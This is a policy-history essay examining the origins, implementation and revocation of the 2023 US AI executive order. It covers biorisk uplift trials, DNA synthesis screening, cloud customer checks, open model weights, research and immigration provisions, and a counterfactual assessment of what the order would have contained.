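RAND was the first to compare people who had a chatbot with people who did not. It announced preliminary work in *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) on 17 October, two weeks before the order was signed. Teams of researchers posing as attackers planned a biological attack on paper. RAND randomly assigned the teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and experts scored the plans.

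The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), found no statistically significant difference between the plans. This was awkward for the case RAND's own staff had made in Washington, where Alstott had told the Senate in September that existing models were "already capable of assisting" attackers. The two statements are barely compatible, since a tool can assist somebody without being any better than a search engine, but a senator is unlikely to have understood the testimony that way.

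The study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counts 15 teams of three people, while other accounts give 12, which matches four scenarios with three teams each. Casagrande, whose firm worked on the study, had reported in December that the teams with chatbots did significantly better on the operational side of their plans, though not on the science. Walsh objected to the claim that chatbots do not increase the risk of an attack, because RAND had looked only at planning.

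OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. This trial also tested only written answers and involved no laboratory work.

The first large test in a real laboratory was published more than two years after the order. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before being randomly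 assigned to two groups, in how to use AI models. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

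The AI group did no better on the main measure. But only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so it could have missed a real effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues also found signs of a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

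Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. The main obstacle seems to have been a lack of hands-on skill, which videos teach better than text does.

How reassuring these results are depends on how much weight one gives to hands-on skill. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overrate it. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical work to make explosives. His case shows that a determined person can learn such skills alone, but not that many people could. Still, a student volunteer is a poor substitute for someone planning mass murder. Anthropic took a cautious approach in May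 2025, adding stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give real help to novices.

The trials give little reason to think that the strongest statements of 2023 were true of that year's models. Amodei's warning was about models two or three years later. The models that Hong and colleagues tested come from that period, and they fell well short of filling in "all the missing pieces" for a novice. But AI companies have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size that uses them.

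### A lower threshold for biological models

The worry extended beyond chatbots to AI models trained on gene or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, which biologists use to predict what a molecule does or to design new ones. Such a model might help an expert make something new, while a chatbot might allow more people to do what experts can already do. Section 4.2 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold.

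Renting enough H100 chips to perform 10^23 operations would have cost about $140,000, a small sum by the standards of the AI industry. But biological models are generally much smaller than chatbots, and the general threshold would not have covered any of them.

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token shows how the threshold compared with the largest biological models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Operations | Multiple of 10^23 |
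|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap, China | July 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version | EvolutionaryScale, US | June 2024 | 1 × 10^24 | 10 |
| Evo 2, largest version | Arc Institute, US | February 2025 | 2 × 10^24 | 20 |

At least one model had already passed the biological threshold when Biden signed the order. Its developer was Chinese, so the duty to report models probably had no practical effect on it. The duty applied to "companies", so it might not have covered universities or non-profit institutes either, although much of the work on biological models takes place in academic laboratories.

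A model trained only on protein data also arguably falls outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The separate threshold would then have had little effect unless computing power alone determined which models companies had to report.

The origin of the figure is unclear, since the order gives no reason for it and Alstott's testimony contains no separate number for biology. Someone may have picked a level near the top of the field in 2023. The Commerce Department left the biological threshold out of its proposed permanent rule, which suggests that few people still supported the figure by then. The threshold is a new provision under any of the tests. Fear of mass harm motivated it, but this was not quite the usual concern about frontier risk, because the models it covers are specialised.

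### The framework and its unfinished replacement

OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, the first working day after its deadline. Suppliers had to screen orders and customers, report suspicious requests, keep records, protect their data and attest that they followed the framework. In it, OSTP said it hoped other research funders would adopt the same rules, which would have covered some buyers without federal grants.

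The condition began to apply to purchases on 26 April 2025, after Trump had revoked the order that required it. Nine days later, on 5 May, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research, aimed mainly at risky experiments on pathogens, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new order kept the link to research funding and added penalties, including up to five years without federal life sciences grants. It also reused the 2023 phrase "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" to describe the intended screening. Screening fitted easily into an order on laboratory research, which supports the view that its justification never depended on AI.

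Advocates of stricter rules welcomed the change because the 2024 framework had relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the May order and criticised self-attestation as a weak safeguard. Two weeks later, Trump's AI Action Plan put DNA screening back into AI policy, where Biden had placed it in 2023. The plan also opposed self-attestation, calling for all institutions with federal research money to be required to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, with real enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

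Of the studies ordered under Section 4.4(a), Homeland Security announced its report on AI and weapons in April 2024, before the order ended, and the National Academies published theirs, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025, after it ended. The Academies found that AI tools could design simple molecules such as toxins and suggest changes to existing viruses, but that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because too little suitable data existed. That finding needed updating by September 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used the Evo models to design complete, working viruses that infect only bacteria. They had started from a well-studied virus and tested their designs in a laboratory, so this was still far from a new human pathogen, but the Academies had advised the government to watch for this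 kind of progress.

OSTP's deadline for the new screening framework was 3 August 2025. In September 2026, the HHS preparedness office's page on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace it. Two presidents have endorsed compulsory screening for federally funded research, but suppliers and laboratories are still waiting for the rules that would replace self-attestation.

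## Cloud customers, AI-made content, open models, research and immigration

The order's rules for cloud companies, like its rules on DNA screening, strengthened an older security measure partly because of AI. The remaining provisions in Sections 4 and 5 have more mixed origins. For instance, a federal copyright inquiry began before the order but in response to chatbots, and parts of the immigration programme were new in 2023 but were not motivated by fear of AI.

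### Cloud customers

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet. In the most basic version, called infrastructure as a service, the customer gets processing power and storage and decides what software to run. A foreign hacker can rent an American server, attack from it and abandon it before investigators get a court order for the records.

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to make this harder. The order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), does not mention AI. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers. Trump's national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), said it closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services*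 (2021) reported that people saw it as a response to the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers had infected a company's software to reach its customers, including government agencies.

The department missed that July 2021 deadline. It asked for public comments in September and received 21, according to the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Some commenters thought hackers were savvy enough to get around the checks. The department had still not proposed a rule when Biden signed the AI order.

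| | Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of the AI order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | American providers check foreign customers | Foreign resellers check their foreign customers too |
| Reports to the government | None on customers' computing work | Each large AI training run by a foreign customer, with the customer's identity |
| Power to cut customers off | Limits or bans on accounts linked to hacking | No sales through resellers that fail to report |
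| Time to propose rules | 180 days | 90 days for reports, 180 for resellers' checks |

The two subsections have different histories. Trump had complained in 2021 that foreign resellers helped hackers evade detection, but the identity checks applied only to American providers. Section 4.2(d) extended the checks to foreign resellers. Its list of records to keep, which includes payment details, email addresses and the IP addresses customers connect from, copies the 2021 list almost item by item and leaves out only the national identification number. Because the subsection builds on the 2021 rules and does not mention AI, it is best classed as a continued provision.

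Section 4.2(c) is the order's clearest example of a provision that extended earlier work. It cites its precursor, and the Commerce Department had been working on cloud customers since 2021, but no earlier rule had covered AI training. The section also partly matches Alstott's proposal for checks on who was running very large computations.

Biden's power to regulate cloud companies came from an emergency concerning cyberattacks, and that affected the order's wording. It covered a foreign customer's model only if the model had capabilities that someone could use in "malicious cyber-enabled activity". On a strict reading, it would not have covered a model that could help make a pathogen but was useless to hackers.

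Until the Commerce Secretary set better conditions, computing power alone determined which models were covered. American developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the machine they used. According to the text in the Federal Register, a foreign customer's model was covered only if it exceeded that figure and was trained on a cluster that reached the order's separate threshold for speed. A foreign company that spent three months training a model on 32,000 H100 chips would have met the first condition but not the second, counting in 16-bit operations.

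The department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024, 91 days after Biden signed the order and two and a half years after Trump's deadline. The rule combined the old identity checks with the new reports on training. As with OMB's memorandum, Biden's order seems to have prompted the government to issue a document that it was already required to issue.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed text. Cloud providers would have had to identify each foreign customer and anyone who owned at least 25% of it, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. American customers were exempt, but providers would in practice have checked every customer to establish who was American. The department dropped the 10^26 figure from the definition of a reportable model and planned to publish the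 technical conditions separately. Its examples of misuse ranged from finding software flaws to spreading disinformation, whereas Trump had been concerned with hacking.

AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025, and the Department of Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since. Its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year does not include the rule among the bureau's most important planned actions, but that list has only three entries, so the omission doesn't prove that officials have dropped it. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the instruction to collect reports on training but left Trump's own 2021 order in place. *House Document 119-13*, a presidential message to the Congress that took office in January 2025, describes the cyber emergency behind the 2021 order as continuing. The department could therefore still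 finish the identity checks.

Officials have meanwhile used export controls to restrict cloud customers. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could rent them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the rule's warning signs included any request for cloud services to train a controlled model for a company headquartered in certain countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* says this appeared to reopen the rental loophole.

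In November 2026 the bureau issued a replacement that covers remote access directly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the limit, compared with about 100,000 for the order's cluster threshold. Overseas data centres that serve companies in these countries must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

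A foreign customer's identity matters again under the new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipping chips. Those controls predate ChatGPT and aim to keep computing power from Chinese developers. They apply whether or not a customer is training a dangerous model, so the new rule does not revive Section 4.2(c).

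### AI-made content

Section 4.5 deals with images, audio, video and text that a computer has generated or heavily altered. It required the Commerce Department to report on ways to label this material, detect it, trace its origin and prevent AI from making abusive sexual images.

There are three main technical approaches, and each has a weakness:

- A watermark is a pattern that the generator hides in its output, such as tiny changes in the colours of a picture. Software can find it later, but heavy editing may destroy it, and someone who runs the generator on their own machine can switch it off.
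- Provenance data is a signed record, attached to a file, of who made it and how. It can prove that an official photograph is genuine, but a screenshot of the photograph doesn't carry the record.
- A detector looks for traces that generators tend to leave. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, but it becomes less reliable as generators improve.

Congress had been worried for several years about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people. The annual defence law of December 2019 required a report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes and authorised a prize competition for detection tools. A year later, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, named after the technique behind most early deepfakes, required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to support research on fake content and NIST to support work on measurements and standards.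 NIST, which later wrote the report under Section 4.5, therefore already had a statutory duty in this field.

By 2023, anyone could make a convincing fake by typing a sentence. In May, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and briefly moved the stock market. Biden was alarmed by voice cloning, which gave the subject priority. The order added deadlines, attention to sexual images and a plan for the government to label its own material.

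Section 4.5 therefore extended earlier work, and it responded to worry about products that people were already using. The order's definition of "synthetic content" even covers material altered by non-AI algorithms.

NIST released a draft report in April 2024 and a final version that November. The report surveyed the available methods and found that none was enough by itself. Trump revoked the order before OMB had to tell agencies how to label their own content. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The act goes much further than Section 4.5, which had asked only for a study of prevention.

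### Open model weights and government data

When a company offers a chatbot through its own website, it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It can no longer do any of these once it publishes the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and train it further on a few examples of answers that comply with dangerous requests, until it stops refusing them. But publishing the weights also lets researchers study the model closely and small firms adapt it without paying its developer for each use.

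Meta brought this problem to Washington's attention, partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In June two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risk. The next month Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed commercial use, in response to demand for open models.

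In Section 4.6, Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The provision was new, since no earlier law or programme had covered the subject. Concern about frontier risk best explains it, because it applies only to models with dangerous abilities and describes the removal of safeguards as a security risk. But Biden also asked about the benefits of open models and did not restrict them.

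The inquiry was mainly about future models. By the usual rule of thumb, Meta used about 5 × 10^23 operations to train the largest LLaMA model, or 0.5% of the order's reporting threshold. The worry was that a company would someday publish a model that could help make a weapon, and that nobody could then withdraw it.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications, published its report on open models on 30 July 2024. The agency judged these models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and textbooks, which people can already use. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance which signs of danger would matter,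 and be ready to act on them.

Later policy has favoured open models. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not open ones, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish weights. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the control on closed weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

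Section 4.7 addressed a similar concern about the government's own data. The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019, requires agencies to list their datasets and make them public where they can. Agencies already had to consider security, including the risk that datasets harmless on their own become dangerous when combined. Biden told them to look specifically for data that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or autonomous cyberattacks, for example by training an AI system on it. Section 4.7 therefore extended an existing requirement in response to concern about frontier AI risks.

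The requirement to review datasets had little time to take effect. A council of agencies' data officers had 270 days to write guidelines, and agencies then had another 180 days to review their datasets. If the council took the full 270 days, the reviews would have been due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

### Research, visas, competition and intellectual property

Section 5 deals much less with danger. Biden wanted more AI research, more foreign experts and more competitors to the largest companies, and the government had been pursuing all three before ChatGPT's release.

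The National AI Research Resource, a plan to give university researchers computing power and data that usually only large companies can afford, is the strongest example of continuity. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created a task force to design it, which started work in June 2021 and delivered its final plan in January 2023, with an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Congress had not provided that money, so Biden told NSF to begin a pilot within 90 days, using whatever agencies and companies could contribute. He also told NSF to follow the task force's "past recommendations," without which it would have had no design to pilot.

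Much of the rest of Section 5.2 expands existing programmes. NSF had to create at least four AI research institutes on top of the 25 it already funded, and the Department of Energy had to train 500 researchers by enlarging courses it already ran. The request for a report on AI in scientific research, "especially given recent developments in AI", most clearly shows the influence of 2023.

The order's wording on immigration shows that much of the work was already in progress. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security to "continue" revising the H-1B visa program for skilled workers, a revision the department had proposed only a week before the signing. The administration had also made it easier in January 2022 for foreign scientists and engineers to study and work in the country. The visa measures covered "critical and emerging technologies" in general, which the order defined using a government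 list from February 2022. In five places, the order only told officials to "consider" a step such as a new rule, perhaps because immigration law left little room for more.

A few immigration tasks look new, including a programme to seek out AI experts at foreign universities and companies and a visa guide in several languages. Excitement about AI in 2023 probably helped get them into the order. But they were meant to help the US compete for talent, so concern about frontier risk or harm from AI products doesn't explain them.

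The 2023 order's competition provisions continue the policy of Executive Order 14036 of July 2021, in which Biden told agencies across the government to act against excessive market power. Section 5.3 of the 2023 order does not cite the earlier one, but it gives agencies the same kind of instruction for AI. It encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers to keep the AI market fair. The part on computer chips gave the Commerce Secretary instructions for carrying out the CHIPS Act of August 2022, for instance by letting small firms join a national research centre.

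Work on patents and work on copyright began at different times. The Patent and Trademark Office first asked the public about inventions made with AI in 2019. In August 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor, which left open how much a human must contribute when AI does part of the work. The office asked about that in February 2023, and Section 5.2(c) of the order gave it 120 days to publish guidance. The legal question was therefore older than the order, though the order included generative AI among the tools the guidance should cover.

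The Copyright Office, by contrast, began its AI study in March 2023, after artists and writers had objected to companies training models on their work. The study was part of that year's surge in concern about AI, but the patent office had already asked some copyright questions in its 2019 consultations. Biden's request for copyright recommendations therefore extended earlier work, although generative AI products prompted it.

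| Provision | Category | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| AI research resource, 5.2(a)(i) | Continued | NSF opened the pilot in January 2024; Trump's AI Action Plan backed a permanent version |
| H-1B revision, 5.1(d)(ii) | Continued | The final rule took effect three days before Biden left office; in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions |
| Recruiting experts abroad, 5.1(c)(ii) | New, for neither kind of risk | The instruction lapsed with the order |
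| Competition, 5.3(a) | Continued | The Federal Trade Commission studied AI companies' partnerships in 2024; Trump revoked the 2021 competition order in August 2025 |
| Patent guidance, 5.2(c)(i) | Continued | The patent office published it in February 2024 and replaced it in November 2025 |
| Copyright recommendations, 5.2(c)(iii) | Extended | Trump revoked the order before they were due |

### Critical infrastructure

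Section 4.3 concerns services such as electricity, water and banking. A January 2021 law had already assigned each sector a federal agency to assess its risks. Biden told these agencies to assess the risks of AI in particular, within 90 days and then every year. He also gave the Treasury 150 days to report on how banks should manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI, and it did so in March 2024. Both tasks extended existing duties to AI.

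In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for infrastructure owners on attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures caused by the poor design or use of AI. Only the first has much to do with the dangerous abilities that the order addresses elsewhere. The third could involve a badly designed program that controls a water plant, with no chatbot, and officials could have written that part before 2023. The White House had until late December 2024 to coordinate steps towards making the guidelines compulsory, but they were still voluntary when Trump took office.

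The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was a new body, and no earlier committee had its job. Biden created it under a 2002 law that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set up advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security named 22 members in April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, civil rights leaders and public officials. In November the board published advice on how cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure owners should divide responsibility for safety. The department ended all memberships of its advisory committees in January 2025.

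Section 4.3(b) gave the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security 180 days each to complete a trial of AI for defence, using systems "such as large-language models" to find and fix flaws in government software. In 2016, the Pentagon's research agency had held a contest for programs that did this automatically, and in August 2023 it had announced a new one using language models. The trials extended this earlier work, and were prompted by the new models' abilities as well as their risks.

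### The national security memorandum

Most of the order did not cover military and intelligence uses of AI. Section 4.8 gave White House staff 270 days to draft a separate memorandum on those uses for the president.

The Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons from 2012, and it and the intelligence agencies adopted principles for AI in 2020. Biden acknowledged this by telling the drafters to consider "current efforts" and to give guidance on the "continued adoption" of AI. But the agencies had no single set of rules from the president, so Section 4.8 is an extended provision. Calling it continued would be nearly as reasonable, since a government adopting AI for defence would probably have wanted common rules at some point.

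The memorandum that Biden signed on 24 October 2024, three months late, reflects 2023's concern about AI risk more clearly than Section 4.8 does. It made the AI Safety Institute, then less than a year old, the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, and told the institute to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. It also told intelligence agencies to help protect AI developers from foreign spies. An accompanying framework drew more on older military policy. It barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

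Revoking the AI order did not cancel the memorandum, which Biden had issued separately. But in the revocation order, Trump also told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

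## What the order would have contained without the 2023 surge

The history of each provision is not enough to determine what Biden would have signed if ChatGPT had alarmed nobody. Agencies can have duties that no executive order mentions. Congress, for example, had already required OMB to issue its memorandum on AI. How much of the work would have gone ahead is therefore a separate question from how much of it would have ended up in one presidential order.

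The answers also depend on what the counterfactual removes. The simplest version keeps the technology, including GPT-4, and removes only the rise in public and official attention. This is slightly artificial, because models that capable would eventually have caused concern. The scenario is reasonably plausible for 2023 and 2024 but becomes less so after that.

### Three baselines

Statutes are the strongest evidence of what the order would have contained anyway. By the end of 2022 Congress had required OMB's memorandum, the inventories of AI uses, rules for AI contracts, the AI RMF and a plan for a national research resource. But statutes don't reliably predict timing, since by November 2022 agencies had met none of the four dated requirements in the AI in Government Act. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*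 (2024) reports that agencies finished all of the AI order's 270-day tasks on schedule. The White House was assessing its own work, and at least one task counted as finished, NIST's guidance on misuse, had produced only a draft. Even so, the contrast suggests that the statutory work would have moved more slowly without a president's attention.

Before November 2022, agencies had also begun or promised work that no AI statute required, including guidance on tenant screening, advice for schools, a review of police technology and new guidance on synthetic DNA. Most of these tasks belonged to one department each, which could have finished without a further order, so they are better evidence of what the government would have done than of what Biden would have signed. At the time, Biden tended to put AI clauses into orders on other subjects, including the policing order of May 2022 and the equity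 order of February 2023. One realistic alternative to the 2023 order is therefore no AI order, only more clauses of that kind and a late memorandum from OMB.

The most detailed outside proposal came from the Center for American Progress. Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023) reported it on 25 April, almost five months after ChatGPT's release and a month after the open letter asking for a pause. Adam Conner, who wrote the proposal, named ChatGPT as the cause of the new interest in AI, so it does not purely reflect what people wanted before the surge, but most of his requests had an older basis.

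| Request in April 2023 | Older basis | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
| Make agencies apply the Blueprint to their own AI | Blueprint, Executive Order 13960 | Drew on it for OMB's minimum practices |
| Have agencies and contractors assess all AI tools under the AI RMF and publish summaries | AI RMF | Used the framework in OMB's guidance, with no such duty on contractors |
| Create a White House AI council | The existing competition council, as a model | Created one |
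| Plan for job losses | A White House study of December 2022 | Asked for two reports |
| Keep the AI market competitive | Competition order of 2021 | Encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to act |
| Study ways to track chips, computer clusters and models | Export controls on chips, for foreign buyers only | Made owners and developers report |
| Assess "potentially existential threats" | None | Required reports on dangerous abilities and studies of weapons risks |

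The order was stronger on security and weaker on rights than the leading proposal from Biden's political side, which Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress. It went further on the last two subjects, where the proposal had asked only for studies and recommendations. It did less on the first two, and did not adopt the proposal's suggestion of using a 1949 law on federal property and purchasing to bind every government contractor.

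In December 2022, the Council of Economic Advisers published a study of AI and work in Europe and the United States, too soon after ChatGPT's release for the chatbot to have prompted it. The study warned that AI might automate "nonroutine" tasks as well as routine ones. A further report on jobs, like the one required by Section 6(a), could plausibly have been included in an order without the fears of 2023.

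In August the Center for American Progress (2023) said that numerous civil, technology and human rights organisations supported making the Blueprint binding, but support voiced that late is weak evidence of demand before the surge.

### A likely smaller order

The chance that Biden would have signed an order devoted to AI before leaving office in January 2025 is probably about even. An order was plausible because Trump had signed two, the Blueprint had no force without a further instrument, and OMB's guidance was embarrassingly late. But Biden had gone 22 months without signing one, and the public record contains no plan for one. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* reports that Obama noticed advances in AI in 2022 and discussed them with Biden. This is weak evidence that an order was coming, because the article gives no month and Biden asked for Obama's help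 with an order only in June 2023.

Without the surge, the order would almost certainly have been much shorter. The 2023 order filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, while Trump's two AI orders filled six and five, and Biden's two equity orders filled five and nine. A reasonable guess is that it would have run to eight or ten pages and been signed in 2024.

The order would have dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI. Biden would have given OMB a new deadline, told agencies to apply some of the Blueprint's principles, and repeated the duty to publish inventories. He would probably have added tasks on discrimination and public benefits, a paragraph on standards that cited the AI RMF, and some help for researchers and skilled immigrants. The likelihoods below assume that he would have signed an order.

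| Part of the 2023 order | In a smaller AI order? | Would the work have gone ahead without one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for agencies' own AI | Very likely | Yes, but later |
| Civil rights, benefits and housing | Likely | Much of it |
| Standards based on the AI RMF | Likely | Yes |
| Research resource and visas | More likely than not | Yes, with less money or speed |
| Reports on jobs | About even | Perhaps |
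| Labelling of AI-made content | Less likely than not | Research only |
| DNA screening as a grant condition | Unlikely | Probably, under biosecurity policy |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Unlikely | Possibly, since the rule was overdue |
| Red-teaming guidelines for developers | Very unlikely | Not on this scale |
| Reports on large models and clusters | Very unlikely | No |

The top and bottom rows are the most certain, because OMB's duty came from a statute and every known proposal to make developers report large models dates from March 2023 or later. The middle rows are guesses about what staff would have chosen to include, and someone who knew the people involved might order them differently.

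One good reason to doubt the bottom row is that officials such as Matheny and Buchanan, who were interested in AI and national security before ChatGPT, might have put a security clause into a smaller order. Judging by their record up to then, the clause would more likely have covered chips, foreign rivals or technology theft than American companies' own safety tests.

### Did the surge create the order or enlarge it?

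The record shows no sign of a plan before November 2022 and a sudden change of priorities afterwards, as one would expect if the surge created the order. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a magazine profile of Bruce Reed, whom Biden and his chief of staff had put in charge of AI strategy, says that in the spring of 2023 Reed began to think the public was not alarmed enough. Fortune (2023) reports that the president's science advisory council devoted two meetings to AI in the months before the drafting.

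An early draft of the order would overturn this reading. No such draft is public, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because the public can't request Biden's papers under the Presidential Records Act until January 2030. He can also keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office.

The order's contents fit the view that the surge expanded and sped up work that was already likely. Many of its tasks had precursors, so officials can't have invented the whole text in 2023. The technology publication Pirate Wires goes furthest, arguing that the first Trump administration began federal AI policy and that Biden gets the credit because ChatGPT appeared while he was in office. Its argument is fair about the rules for agencies and the early work on standards, but it doesn't explain the reporting requirements for large models, which had no equivalent under Trump. No decision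 memo from 2022 or official's recollection of that year has come to light to support the claim that an order itself was already likely.

A third account treats the order as a civil-rights document with an added chapter on security. The Center for American Progress's proposal is organized roughly that way, starting with the Blueprint and addressing existential threats near the end. The two subjects also had separate advocates. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico report of October 2023, describes advisers financed by Open Philanthropy who wanted attention to long-term dangers, and critics who thought those dangers speculative. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, feared that Congress would act on AI only once and would address the wrong problem.

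The dates count against this account. According to the same report, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI on 19 April 2023, after showing it to about 40 congressional staff. Conner's proposal came out six days later. Both sets of ideas thus reached Washington as plans for action within a week of each other, well into the surge, and nobody has shown that a civil-rights order was already being prepared to which the security provisions could be added. The account also leaves out research, immigration, competition and the government's own use of AI, which make up a large part of the order. Venkatasubramanian's fear applied less to an executive order than to a bill, because Biden could assign more than 100 tasks at once and did not have to choose between the two camps.

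The evidence suggests that the 2023 surge led to the decision to issue one very large order. Except mainly for the duties on developers, most of the order's contents were older work that the surge expanded or sped up.

### The revocation and the review that followed

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, along with dozens of other Biden orders. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, writes that Trump called the requirement to share safety tests one of Biden's most "radical practices". The revocation could not change statutes, and it left agencies' published documents in force.

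Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required three White House advisers, on science, AI and national security, to review every policy, rule and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The advisers had to identify any that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions where a change would take time. Trump set no deadline for the review and did not require the advisers to publish the results, so the order produced no official list of what survived.

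This test did not depend on a provision's age. Trump also told OMB to revise M-24-10 and its companion on AI contracts within 60 days, rather than withdraw them. Withdrawing M-24-10 without a replacement would have put OMB back in breach of the 2020 Act. OMB finished ten days late, a shorter delay than its earlier ones. Trump's order took its definition of AI from a 2020 law that Biden had also used.

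Trump's order also required an action plan within 180 days. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) reports that the plan came out on 23 July with three further orders, on ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centres, and exports of American AI. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) prepared a paper for a hearing on the plan. The paper also set out agencies' duties under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was still in force after two changes of president.

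The survival of the order's provisions gives mixed support for sorting them by origin, because older provisions did not consistently outlast newer ones.

| Origin | Kept, replaced or revived | Ended or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Older work | AI use inventories, AI RMF, research resource | Equity duties, policing order, guidance on hiring algorithms |
| Work that the surge added or probably strengthened | Chief AI officers, government tests of frontier models, DNA screening as a grant condition | Reports on large models, reports on foreign customers' AI training, safety and security board |

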